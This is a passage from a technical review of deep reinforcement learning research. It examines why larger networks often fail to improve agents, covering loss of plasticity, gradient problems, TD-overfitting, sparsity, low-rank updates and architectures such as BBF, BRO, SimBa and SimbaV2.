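More varied data for each update probably delays loss of plasticity in PPO, judging by the smaller weights and fewer dormant units. Mayor and colleagues did not compare their trained networks with newly initialized ones on a new task, so it is unknown how long the delay lasts.

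More updates can also hide the loss of plasticity. After Adaptive RR raised the replay ratio to 2 on Quadruped Run, the share of active units in the critic fell faster, but the agent also learned faster. Ma and colleagues call this loss benign, because an agent with only one task mainly has to refine what it already knows. Rainbow's poor results on returning to earlier games suggest that the loss may become harmful when the task changes.

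## Why do larger networks often do no better?

Spending extra computation on a larger network often doesn't raise the agent's score, and sometimes the agent stops learning altogether. Large networks might lose plasticity faster than small ones. Other possible reasons are unstable gradients, poor TD targets, and settings tuned for small networks.

### Early experiments with width and depth

In *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021) used SAC to train a simulated ant to walk, testing every combination of five network widths (128 to 2,048 units per layer) and five depths (1 to 16 hidden layers). Wider networks scored higher at almost every depth. Extra layers did not consistently help, and with 256 units per layer they lowered the score.

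The number of weights alone can't explain this, because the network with more weights learned better. Its two layers of 2,048 units have about 4.2 million weights between them, while the 16 layers of 256 units have about 1 million in total between successive layers.

Ota and colleagues then plotted the critic's loss around the final weights of these two networks. The wide network's loss surface was nearly bowl-shaped, and the deep network's was much more irregular. They concluded that sharp curvature, not vanishing gradients, made the deep network hard to train. However, such a plot shows the loss along only two of a million or more directions.

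Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, studied agents that learn control from images. They kept the image encoder unchanged and doubled the hidden layers of the actor and critic from two to four. They tested 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task, and the deeper networks scored higher on some tasks but lower on many others. They also tried a larger network with residual connections and layer normalisation, techniques that had made larger networks possible in other fields. It often did worse than the small network, and on some tasks it failed completely.

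On a task where the larger network failed, Bjorck and colleagues found that the critic's loss on the replay buffer started at about the same level as in the smaller network, then rose dramatically. The larger network's gradients also grew and showed large spikes, especially in the actor. The rising loss suggests that overfitting was not the cause, even though the agents had only 500,000 samples to learn from, because a network that overfits should have a low loss on its training data.

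They blamed the way the actor learns. Its gradient has to pass back through every layer of the critic, and each layer can enlarge it by up to that layer's largest singular value. If every layer can triple a gradient, two layers can enlarge it 9 times and four layers 81 times. Spectral normalisation limits this factor to 1 per layer, so Bjorck and colleagues applied it to all but the first and last layers. They tested it on SAC and on DDPG, an older actor-critic agent. These are DDPG's scores:

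| Task | Small network | Larger network | Larger network with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, rare rewards | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

The larger network could do these tasks, because it did them well once spectral normalisation controlled its gradients. Its scores without it do not suggest a gradual loss of plasticity. An agent that scores 6 out of 1,000 has hardly learned anything, so either its network lost the ability to learn very early or training was unstable from the start. The detailed measurements of loss and gradients come from only one task, so instability may not explain every failure.

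### Which part of the agent fails?

Later designs raised the limit on useful network size but did not remove it. SimBa, a network design with residual connections and several kinds of normalisation, let agents use more than 10 million parameters. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested larger SimBa networks by training SAC and DDPG on the hardest dog and humanoid tasks, with eight runs per setting. Doubling the default width, which increased the network from about 4.5 million to about 17 million parameters, improved performance. Networks wider than that did worse, and so did networks with more layers than the default.

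These experiments enlarged the actor and critic together. To separate them, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an agent called MR.Q, which trains three parts in different ways. The encoder learns to predict the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, while the critic and actor learn in the usual way. The researchers enlarged one part at a time, making it three or five times as wide and as deep, and tested each on Dog Run and Humanoid Run. All the networks in this comparison are dense:

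| Part | Parameters (millions) | Layer normalisation only | Layer normalisation and residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2, 37, 154 | Scales poorly | Keeps its performance at every size |
| Critic | 3, 33, 139 | Collapses at larger sizes | Avoids the worst collapse but does not scale well |
| Actor | 1.3, 16, 69 | Collapses at the largest size | Avoids collapse |

The critic is therefore the hardest part to enlarge. This fits the idea that bootstrapping causes the difficulty, because the encoder, which learns mainly from recorded experience, could be enlarged without trouble once it had a suitable design. But bootstrapping can't be the only cause, because without residual connections the actor also collapsed, even though its critic stayed at the default size. These results come from only two tasks, and the encoder, actor and critic differ in size as well as in how they learn.

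When Ma and colleagues enlarged all three parts of MR.Q to a total of 362 million parameters, the standard agent failed completely. Adding residual connections prevented this failure.

### Do larger networks lose more plasticity?

In the SimBa experiments, Ma and colleagues compared dense networks of 4.5 million and 109 million parameters for signs of lost plasticity. The small network's critic stayed healthy throughout training. In the large network's critic, the share of dormant units rose and the gradients collapsed late in training. Its features also had a lower effective rank, although it had five times as many units per layer. The actor showed little damage at either size.

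Some earlier experiments suggest instead that larger networks lose less plasticity. Nikishin and colleagues found that larger networks gained less from plasticity injection when they tested it with Double DQN, and Lyle and colleagues found that only small networks got worse in tests with random targets. A moderate increase in size may protect a network, while a very large increase may cause new problems. The tests also differ, since Lyle and colleagues measured plasticity directly, on fixed images.

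Dormancy, gradient size and rank are also only indirect signs of lost plasticity. In the module-by-module tests, some of the 139-million-parameter critics lost most of their rank while few of their units were dormant, so neither rank nor dormancy is a reliable measure of plasticity on its own.

### Small critics can produce worse targets

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found that large critics predicted values more accurately than small ones, which suggests that large critics are not always less able to learn. They varied the network width from 256 to 4,096 units and the batch size from 4 to 4,096 transitions, and measured the TD error during training on both the replay buffer and validation transitions.

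In the paper's detailed example, in which a humanoid robot has to crawl, wider critics had lower errors on both the replay buffer and the validation data. Larger batches reduced the error on the replay buffer at every width. But in critics with 256 or 512 units per layer, increasing the batch size eventually stopped reducing the validation error or made it worse. Wider critics could use much larger batches before this happened.

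Fu and colleagues call the problem TD-overfitting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training data, because here the small networks suffer most. They suggest the following explanation:

1. A small critic has to use the same features for many different states and actions, so an update for one changes its predictions for others.
2. These side effects enter the next TD targets, which then contain errors.
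3. A large batch makes each update follow the targets more precisely, including their errors.
4. The updated critic produces new targets, and the errors can build up.

To test whether poor targets were responsible, the researchers trained a second critic alongside the main one. This passive critic learned from the main critic's targets, but its predictions never affected the targets or the agent's behaviour. When the main critic had 512 units per layer, even a passive critic with 2,048 had a high validation error. When the main critic had 2,048 units, a passive critic with only 512 or 1,024 learned its targets quite well. How well the passive critic learned depended more on the main critic's size than on its own.

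This is good evidence that a larger critic can make bootstrapping work better. It doesn't directly contradict the finding that dense SimBa networks deteriorate, because Fu and colleagues changed only the width of BRO and SimbaV2, two strongly regularised designs. Both results could hold if extra width improves the targets until some other problem outweighs the benefit, and the better designs delay that point.

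With these designs, the benefit of size was regular enough to predict. Fu and colleagues extended the earlier formula for the replay ratio by adding a term for the size of the network:

D(σ, N) ≈ D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

As before, D is the number of environment steps needed and σ is the replay ratio. N is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If β is 0.5 and the last term is 100,000 steps, a network four times as large reduces that term to 50,000. The formula's average error was 10% on the settings used to fit it and 18% on larger or smaller ones. For a fixed amount of computation, increasing both network size and the replay ratio worked best. Increasing only network size required 11% more data on average, and increasing only the replay ratio required 26% more.

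### What happens to gradients in deep networks

In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) investigated why depth is especially harmful. They first trained networks of different sizes to classify CIFAR-10 images. With fixed labels, both shallow and deep networks fitted the data well. When they repeatedly shuffled the labels, the shallow networks partly recovered after each change, while the deep ones collapsed. Gradients stayed stable at every size when the labels were fixed, but shrank in deeper and wider networks when the labels changed.

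This is some of the clearest evidence that size can make the loss of plasticity worse. The deep networks could learn when starting from fresh weights but lost that ability as the labels changed. The comparison isn't exact, because shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures and harder to learn than the true ones.

The same pattern appeared in PQN. On two Atari games, deeper networks had lower scores, smaller gradients, more dormant units and lower feature rank. Similar tests with DQN and Rainbow gave the same general result.

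Gradients vanish or explode because each layer multiplies the gradient that passes back through it. If every layer passes on 70% of the gradient, about half remains after two layers, but only 0.3% after 16. The layers closest to the input then receive almost no signal about how to change, and dead ReLUs weaken that signal further.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested two remedies:

- **Extra connections.** They passed the output of the image-processing layers directly to every later hidden layer. Gradients could then return to those early layers without crossing the whole network.
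- **A different optimiser.** They replaced the usual optimiser with Kron, which estimates how the effects of different weights depend on each other. Adam and similar methods adjust each weight separately.

Either change alone prevented the collapse in deep PQN networks. With both changes, PQN improved in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83%. PPO improved in 84% of the games, with a median gain of 31%. In the image experiment, deep networks with both changes recovered quickly each time the labels changed.

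They also changed only the optimiser in agents with the SimBa design. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, SAC and DDPG got worse as their networks grew. With Kron, larger networks did better. SimBa networks can therefore benefit from greater size without changes to their design, and much of the earlier limit seems to come from how researchers trained them.

These experiments show that better optimisation can prevent the failure, but not that small gradients caused it. The extra connections also give every layer direct access to the image features, which would help even if the gradients had not been small. Kron changes the direction of every update as well as its size, so its benefit may not come only from correcting small gradients.

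Findings about deep networks also conflict. Bjorck and colleagues saw gradients explode, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues saw them vanish. Both findings can be right, because one network had an actor that learned through the critic and the other had no separate actor. The findings on curvature are harder to reconcile. Ota and colleagues saw an irregular loss surface in a deep network, whereas Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured almost no curvature in theirs. The latter measure adds up the curvature in all directions, so strong upward and downward curves could cancel out. The agents and tasks also differed.

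### Removing most of the connections

If the extra weights in a large network cause the trouble, removing them should help, even when the number of units stays the same. Ma and colleagues tested this with SimBa by deleting connections at random before training began. Each layer has a mask M, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as its weight matrix W. The network uses only the weights where the mask has a one:

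W_used = M × W (entry by entry)

The mask never changes, so a deleted connection never returns. Larger layers lose a greater share of their weights, because the share a layer keeps is proportional to

1 / (units in the previous layer) + 1 / (units in this layer)

A layer that connects 512 units to 512 others therefore keeps twice the share of one that connects 1,024 to 1,024.

In one comparison, the researchers made the network larger but kept the number of trainable weights at about 17 million, the best size for a dense network. A network with room for 109 million weights has to lose about 84% of them to meet this limit. The larger sparse networks scored higher than the dense network with 17 million weights, and higher than dense networks that had as many units as the sparse ones but several times as many trainable weights.

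In another comparison, Ma and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the connections. The 109-million-parameter network improved steadily as they removed more, and its returns were up to 40% higher than the dense version's on tasks such as Humanoid Walk and Dog Run. The default network improved a little when it lost a few connections but got much worse when it lost most of them. With 90% removed, it would have only about 450,000 weights left, compared with nearly 11 million in the large network.

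The weights were deleted at random before training, so pruning can't have worked by identifying the least useful weights or repairing damage from training. The large sparse critic had fewer dormant units, higher feature rank and stronger gradients than the large dense one, and its gradients for different inputs conflicted less. Because pruning changed all of these at once, the experiment is a strong test of whether density matters but provides little evidence about why.

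Before training, Ma and colleagues scored how strongly each network favours simple functions. SimBa's improvements had raised the score from 5.8 to 6.3, and pruning added another 0.3 to 0.4. Sparse networks may therefore do better partly because they start with a more suitable bias, which is unrelated to plasticity lost later.

Ma and colleagues tested sparsity in agents that learn from each transition once and never store it. They compared permanent pruning with a method that sets most of the weights to zero at the start but lets them grow during training. Both helped the agents learn from less data, so sparsity can help even when the missing connections are allowed to form later.

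Researchers can also prune networks gradually during training. Ma and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Obando-Ceron and others did this with value-based agents, removing the smallest weights. This greatly improved large networks and helped agents benefit from greater width. In their module-by-module study, Ma and colleagues say the method did not carry over to actor-critic agents.

That study helps explain why. It included a gradual schedule that starts with a dense network and ends with 60% of the connections gone:

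share removed = 0.6 − 0.6 × (1 − progress)²

Progress runs from 0 to 1 over the pruning period, so the agent has lost 45% of its connections halfway through. The researchers compared this gradual pruning with three other approaches: a fixed random mask, a network that starts sparse and becomes dense, and a network that always lacks 60% of its connections but regularly changes which ones are missing. The last approach removes the smallest weights and adds connections where the gradient is largest.

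Gradual pruning helped large critics, but changing which connections were missing during training helped them more consistently. For large actors, every method that changed the connections during training made learning less stable, and a fixed random mask worked best. Pruning both networks the same way may therefore help the critic and harm the actor. This also limits what pruning can show about plasticity, because a change that keeps more units active can still lower the score.

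### Could tuning or easy tasks explain the pattern?

Researchers usually choose an agent's settings for a small network, then keep them when they enlarge it. Ma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 256 for every size of SimBa. Yet the best settings may change a great deal with size. At a replay ratio of 8, Fu and colleagues found that the best batch size varied about 40-fold between their smallest and largest networks. Their formula for it is

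best batch size ≈ (a / σ^α) × 1 / (1 + b / N^β)

The constants here are separate from those in the formula for data. As N grows, the second factor rises towards 1, so the best batch size increases with network size but eventually levels off. A batch size chosen for a small network could be far too small for a large one.

However, a poor choice did only moderate harm. Agents whose batches were between a sixteenth and an eighth of the best size needed 52% more data to reach the same score, and those whose batches were 8 to 16 times too large needed 30% more. Fu and colleagues also found that the learning rate generally mattered less than the batch size. Needing this much extra data could make a larger network look no better than a small one, but it could hardly explain a total collapse. Agents with less regularisation may be more sensitive, so these figures don't rule out poor tuning as the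 reason dense SimBa networks fail. Kron's success makes poor tuning more plausible, since it shows that one choice about training can reverse the effect of size.

Easy tasks can also hide the benefits of a larger network. Ota and colleagues combined wide networks with extra connections between layers, separately trained features and 64 environments running in parallel. With these changes, SAC's best average return rose only from 3,317 to 3,467 on Hopper, the simplest of their five robot tasks, but from 6,093 to 14,858 on Humanoid. They think performance on Hopper had already reached its limit. The other changes contributed to the gain on Humanoid, but in an ablation on the ant task, returns fell significantly when they reduced only the width, from 2,048 to 256 units.

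Too little fresh data can have a similar effect. On the ant task, Ota and colleagues widened networks with separately trained features, and returns levelled off at around 8,000. When they added parallel environments, returns kept rising with width.

A score limit can explain why a large network does no better, but not why it does worse. It also can't explain the SimBa results, because Ma and colleagues chose difficult tasks and left out Dog Stand, where the default network already scored above 900.

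### Is lost plasticity the cause?

The best evidence that lost plasticity lowers the scores of very large dense critics comes from resets. When Ma and colleagues reset the large dense SimBa network during training, it started improving again and performed significantly better, so something in its old weights had been holding it back. Resetting the large sparse network brought no benefit and sometimes did slight harm. The two networks had the same number of units, so size alone did not determine whether a reset helped.

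That something was probably a loss of plasticity, given the dormant units and collapsed gradients. But as in earlier experiments, the reset may also have helped by erasing inflated value predictions. Plasticity injection would separate the two explanations more clearly, and so would comparing how well trained and fresh critics of several sizes learn the same new targets. The experiments on SimBa and MR.Q relied on indirect signs instead.

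A larger network can still perform better even when it shows strong signs of lost plasticity. Ma and colleagues also widened the critic, but not the actor, of DrQ-v2, the image-based agent from their earlier work on replay ratios. With a critic four times as wide, a large fraction of the units became inactive on Quadruped Run. Yet on the two tasks they tested, scores rose gradually as dense critics got wider. Removing 80% of the connections kept more units active and raised the scores further, so the inactive units may have reduced the gain from widening the critic.

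## Which network designs let larger agents improve?

Between 2023 and 2025, four designs made larger networks useful on standard benchmarks: BBF on Atari games, and BRO, SimBa and SimbaV2 on simulated robots. They mostly combine techniques that researchers had already tried separately, such as residual connections, normalisation and weight decay.

### BBF: a wider network for Atari

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, started from SR-SPR, the Atari agent that D'Oro and colleagues had trained at high replay ratios with the help of resets. They replaced its three convolutional layers with a 15-layer residual network and made every layer four times as wide. They also changed how the agent trains:

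- **Harder resets.** Every 40,000 updates, both agents replace the last layers completely. SR-SPR moves the convolutional weights 20% of the way towards fresh random values, while BBF moves them 50% of the way.
- **Weight decay.** BBF adds this to limit overfitting.
- **A shrinking horizon.** After each reset, BBF's targets add up ten steps of real rewards before they rely on the network's own prediction. Over the next 10,000 updates, this falls to three steps. A long horizon speeds up learning at first, but a short one gives more accurate values in the end.
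- **A growing discount factor.** It rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period, so the agent gradually gives more weight to distant rewards.

On Atari-100k, BBF's interquartile mean exceeded the human level. This was about twice SR-SPR's score for nearly the same computation.

SR-SPR did best at one or two times the standard width, while BBF kept improving up to four times and did about as well at eight times as at four. SR-SPR also uses resets, so resets alone don't make a wide network useful. The residual network also beat the older convolutional one at every width, even though the older one had about 50% more parameters.

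Schwarzer and colleagues then removed one component at a time and ran each version 15 times. Weight decay helped more at a replay ratio of 8 than at 2, and a fixed horizon of either 3 or 10 steps made the agent perform much worse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important component, followed by the higher replay ratio and the resets.

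### BRO: a larger critic for robot control

BBF enlarged the layers that process images. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, instead enlarged the critic of SAC. Their agent, BRO, learns from direct measurements of a simulated body, and its critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. The critic has residual connections and layer normalisation after every dense layer. BRO also uses weight decay, full resets and a replay ratio of 10.

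BRO is "optimistic" because it averages its two critics' predictions instead of taking the lower one, and because it explores with a second actor that favours actions whose value might be high.

BRO reached more than 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 18 for a version of SAC with resets and a replay ratio of 32. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, MetaWorld and MyoSuite, which simulates a human hand handling objects.

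In tests of critics with 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, the gains levelled off at around 5 million. Enlarging the critic was more efficient than adding updates. A critic with 26 million parameters and a replay ratio of 1 did much better than a small critic with a ratio of 15, in a third of the time.

The network design performed poorly in ordinary SAC, so it was not enough by itself. Performance fell most in the ablations that restored a standard-sized critic, a replay ratio of 1 or the use of the lower of two predictions. Optimistic exploration added about 10%. Several of these additions helped critics with 1 million or 5 million parameters but not the one with 26 million, so a large critic may make some of them unnecessary.

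Some of BBF's techniques did not carry over to BRO. Longer reward horizons, for example, brought no improvement, possibly because rewards are more frequent in BRO's tasks than on Atari.

### How a signal passes through SimBa

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, looked for a network that would benefit from size without a new training method. In the default critic, which has about 4.5 million parameters, a signal passes through these steps:

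1. The network subtracts each input's running average and divides by its running standard deviation. A joint speed of 30, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, becomes 2.
2. A linear layer turns the inputs into a vector x of 512 numbers.
3. A residual block makes a copy of x and applies layer normalisation to it. One linear layer expands the copy to 2,048 numbers, a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and another linear layer reduces the result to 512.
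4. The block adds this result to the original x and passes the sum to a second block, which does the same.
5. After a final layer normalisation, the output layer computes the prediction.

Each block therefore computes

x_new = x + F(x)

where F stands for everything in step 3. The gradient returns by both routes. One part goes through F, and the other goes straight back through the addition at full strength. Suppose F passes back only 10% of a gradient. Two such layers in a row, without the addition, would leave 1%. With the addition, the full gradient still gets through, plus whatever F contributes. Even if every ReLU in a block died, x would still reach the next block, changed only by a constant.

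BRO's network also has residual blocks, but it applies a ReLU before the first one. SimBa has no ReLU on the direct path from input to output, so its network can stay close to a linear function where that is enough.

On three humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues widened SAC's actor and critic from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters in total. The ordinary network got worse as it grew, while the SimBa design kept improving. Ma and colleagues later found that SimBa's performance fell beyond about 17 million parameters.

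On the seven dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, often called DMC-Hard, SimBa raised average return by 570 points for SAC, 480 for DDPG, and 170 for TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model. SimBa scored 706 on these tasks, close to the 693 scored by a faster version of BRO with a replay ratio of 2.

Adding only residual connections to SAC's ordinary network gained 50 points, and adding only layer normalisation gained 150. Adding all the components together gained 550, so much of the benefit came from the other components or from how the components work together. Input normalisation and its timing both mattered a great deal. Many programs normalise observations before storing them in the replay buffer, so identical observations can be stored with different values as the running averages change. SimBa avoids this by normalising each observation when the network uses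 it.

### SimbaV2: weights and features of fixed length

SimBa's layer normalisation does not stop the network's weights from growing. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore introduced SimbaV2, which keeps feature vectors at length 1 and rescales every weight vector to length 1 after each update.

In place of the addition in a SimBa block, SimbaV2 mixes the old and new vectors:

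x_new = (1 − α) × x + α × F(x), rescaled to length 1

The network learns a separate α for each feature, starting at 1/3 when there are two blocks. If x is (1, 0) and F(x) is (0, 1), the initial mix is (0.67, 0.33), and rescaling it to unit length gives (0.89, 0.45).

Rescaling the inputs would lose information, because observations of (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0). To prevent this, SimbaV2 adds an extra input with a constant value of 3 before rescaling. The two observations are then (1, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 3), which still differ after rescaling. SimbaV2 also scales the rewards to keep the targets at a similar size across tasks, and trains the critic with a classification loss.

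With a replay ratio of 2, the average scores after a million steps were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | SimBa | SimbaV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots | 5 | 1.147 | 1.617 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, easier tasks | 21 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| DMC-Hard | 7 | 0.706 | 0.729 |
| MyoSuite | 10 | 0.743 | 0.847 |
| HumanoidBench | 14 | 0.606 | 0.776 |
| All | 57 | 0.780 | 0.892 |

The gains were large on MuJoCo and on HumanoidBench, where the agent controls a model of a real humanoid robot, but the confidence intervals overlapped on both parts of the DeepMind Control Suite.

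SimBa and SimbaV2 both improved on DMC-Hard as their critics were widened from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, SimBa levelled off while SimbaV2 kept improving.

In the ablations, the average score over all tasks fell from 0.892 to 0.809 when the inputs were not rescaled to length 1, and to 0.810 without the extra constant. It fell to 0.846 with a squared-error loss and to 0.852 without reward scaling. These four versions had only three runs each, so it is uncertain which components matter most. Keeping the learning rate constant lowered the score to 0.863, and had similarly hurt Normalize-and-Project in Rainbow.

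The SimbaV2 paper presents its design as working with the same settings everywhere. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) disputes this, because both SimBa and SimbaV2 take the lower of two critics' predictions on HumanoidBench but use a single critic elsewhere.

### Experts or tokens?

Another way to add parameters is to replace one large layer with several small networks, called experts. Obando-Ceron and colleagues did this in 2024 with Rainbow on Atari. Scores rose as the number of experts grew but fell when the ordinary layer was widened, according to *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024). Using experts did not bring similar gains for PPO or SAC.

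Suppose that the convolutional layers turn a game screen into an 11 × 11 grid, with 32 numbers for each position. An ordinary network flattens this grid into a single list of 3,872 numbers and feeds it to a dense layer. A soft mixture of experts works differently:

1. It treats the 32 numbers at each position as a unit, called a token, which gives 121 tokens.
2. It computes several weighted averages of all the tokens, using weights that it learns.
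3. Each expert processes its own share of these averages.
4. The network mixes the experts' outputs back into 121 tokens and passes them to the output layer.

The original explanation was that the experts make the network usefully sparse. Sokar and colleagues tested each part of the design separately on 20 games, with five runs per game. One large expert did about as well as several small ones, and using more than four experts added little. Letting each expert process as many averages as there were tokens also made little difference, so the benefit did not depend on experts specialising.

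They then removed the experts. In a simplified version of Rainbow, they applied the dense layer to each token separately and summed or averaged the results before the output layer. This change alone could improve scores significantly, so most of the benefit seems to come from using tokens.

Tokens also reduce the number of weights. In the example, a dense layer of 512 units needs about 2 million weights for the flattened list but only 16,384 for tokens, because it applies the same weights to each one. To test whether the layout of the screen mattered, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the grid the same way every time before dividing them into tokens. This left the number of weights unchanged but gave the worst result of all the token types they compared. Some of the trouble with wide networks on Atari may therefore come from flattening the image features, which discards information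 about which features are close together.

### Batch normalisation and low-rank updates

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values across a whole training batch, whereas layer normalisation works within a single input. CrossQ, an agent from 2024, uses batch normalisation and removes the target network. In the SimbaV2 comparison, CrossQ scored 1.475 on the five MuJoCo tasks, above SimBa and below SimbaV2.

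Batch normalisation cancels changes in the scale of the weights, so growing weights can lower the effective learning rate here too. Weight normalisation can counter this by controlling the length of the weight vectors. Palenicek and colleagues combined the two methods in 2025, and *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as a promising approach to scaling.

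Zhuang and colleagues themselves limit how the weights can change. They freeze each large weight matrix in the critic's residual blocks at its random starting values, W₀, and learn only a correction:

W = W₀ + B × A

A and B are narrow matrices. For a layer that connects 1,024 units to 4,096, W₀ has about 4.2 million entries. With a rank of 96, A and B together have 96 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 491,520 entries. Every unit can still contribute to the prediction, but changes to the layer's weights can use at most 96 independent directions.

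The researchers compared this method with ordinary dense critics and with sparse critics that had a similar number of trainable weights. These are average returns on DMC-Hard, with five runs per task:

| Critic | Total parameters in dense version | Dense | Sparse | Low-rank updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 4.6 million | 701 | 607 | 701 |
| SimbaV2 | 34.8 million | 720 | 731 | 777 |
| BRC | 136 million | 625 | 713 | 755 |

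BRC is a successor to BRO that uses a similar network and a classification loss. Low-rank updates did not change the average performance of the small SimbaV2 critic but clearly helped both large critics. These updates save little time or memory because every prediction still requires the full network.

Low-rank updates can help a critic, apparently because they stop it from following errors in its own targets too closely. In a small experiment, Zhuang and colleagues trained critics on a chain of 15 states with known true values. The dense critic was the most accurate when the critics learned from those true values. But when they learned from TD targets and a fixed set of random experience, critics with low-rank updates had smaller errors, and a rank of 1 worked best.

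The evidence for this is mixed in the larger tasks. On Dog Run, low-rank updates gave the highest return and the lowest TD error on transitions the critic had not trained on. On a task where a humanoid robot walks over rough ground, they gave the highest return but not the lowest error.

### Why the critic gains more than the actor

In most of these designs, the critic is much larger than the actor. SimBa's critic is 512 units wide by default, and its actor is 128. Lee and colleagues found that a wider or deeper critic generally improved performance, with width helping more than depth, while a larger actor tended to reduce it. Nauman and colleagues found no benefit from enlarging BRO's actor. A larger actor probably doesn't help because the actor has a simpler job, which is to find a good action in each state without having to predict the value of every other action.

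An actor can still be too small. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) left the design of SAC's critics unchanged and cut each of the actor's two layers from 256 units to 128, 32 or 8. The smallest actor had about 1% of the original's weights. As the actor shrank, performance fell, and the critics overfitted more and tended to have more dormant units.

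Poor data was a large part of the problem. When a full-sized actor learned from experience collected by a smaller one, it did worse the smaller the collecting actor was. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-sized actor's experience, especially on the tasks where its small size had done the most harm, so it could represent better behaviour than it could discover alone.

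Agents with small actors also predicted values that were too low and chose less varied actions. When Mastikhina and colleagues used the average or the higher of the two critics' values instead of the lower one, many of the small actors improved greatly. On Hopper Hop, some beat the full-sized actor trained with the lower value. The effect was weaker for agents that learned from images.

This may help explain why SimBa and BRO work well with small actors, since BRO never takes the lower of two predictions and SimBa does so only on HumanoidBench.

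### How large can a useful network be now?

Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest that dense critics still gain little beyond a moderate size. Making SimbaV2's critic more than seven times as large raised its average on DMC-Hard by only 19 points, from 701 to 720. That gain is smaller than the 28-point difference between two research groups' results for the smaller critic, which averaged 729 in the original SimbaV2 experiments.

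That comparison doubled both the width and the number of blocks. Extra depth has usually helped less than extra width, so a critic that was only wider might have gained more. Fu and colleagues adjusted the batch size to the network and also found a steady benefit from width in BRO and SimbaV2.

With low-rank updates, the same enlargement raised the score by 76 points, from 701 to 777. Enlarging the critic for a single control task can therefore help up to at least 35 million parameters when the training method limits how the critic can change. The BRC result shows that a critic with 136 million parameters can also learn well, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test smaller BRC critics, so it is unclear whether the extra size helped.

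Some of these tasks also leave little room for improvement. On Dog Stand, both large and small SimbaV2 critics scored above 950 out of 1,000. On Humanoid Run, none averaged more than 224, so the overall average hides large differences between tasks.

There is less evidence about agents that learn from images. Kim and colleagues adapted SimBa's ideas to visual control in 2026 but left wider and deeper networks to future work. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether combining several networks would help BBF-style agents scale further on Atari.

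### Do these designs preserve plasticity?

The ablations suggest that much of the benefit from size comes from more stable value learning, while preserved plasticity matters more for how many updates a network can take. None of these studies directly compared a trained critic with a fresh one on new targets, so the evidence is indirect.

SimBa shows fewer signs of lost plasticity than an ordinary network. Lee and colleagues found that it had fewer dormant units and smaller feature norms, and on DMC-Hard its features also had a higher rank. But when they removed one component of SimBa at a time, returns fell while these measures hardly changed, so the components must also help in some way that the measures do not capture.

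Lee and colleagues think SimBa works because it favours simple functions. They gave untrained networks a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the outputs varied across it. Across 12 designs of about the same size, those with smoother outputs tended to earn higher returns, with a correlation of 0.54, or 0.79 among designs with input normalisation. As with sparse networks, this preference exists before training, so it isn't a result of preserved plasticity. Removing input normalisation made the network look simpler by this measure but lowered its returns, so simplicity isn't the whole explanation.

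Nauman and colleagues' results on the Dog tasks point to unstable values. They trained BRO with three different networks and averaged the following measurements, except the final return, over training:

| Network | Final return | Gradient size | Mean predicted value | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's own | 764 | 36 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 74 | 88 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Ordinary | 167 | 96,100 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

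The true values in these tasks cannot exceed 100 with a discount of 0.99, so the ordinary network's predictions were far too high, even though BRO regularly resets its networks. Spectral normalisation kept the gradients moderate, but the TD error was still large and the return was the lowest, so controlling gradients was not enough.

The evidence on resets is less consistent. Nauman and colleagues report that their largest critic without resets nearly matched standard BRO. But in Lee and colleagues' tests on DMC-Hard, BRO without resets scored below 300 at every replay ratio. Resets improved SimBa further but made SimbaV2 slightly worse. As in earlier experiments, comparing agents with and without resets can't show whether plasticity or stable value estimates made the difference.

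The clearest evidence that plasticity matters comes from a version of SimbaV2 that kept the classification loss and reward scaling but not the fixed-length weights and features. On DMC-Hard, this version still improved as its critic grew, though it did slightly worse than SimbaV2 at the larger sizes. But raising its replay ratio above 2 did not help, whereas SimbaV2's score rose from 0.729 at a ratio of 2 to 0.769 at 4, then stayed about the same at 8. Fixed lengths keep the effective learning rate steady, which should matter more as the number of updates grows.

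## Do larger networks help more under a different training objective?

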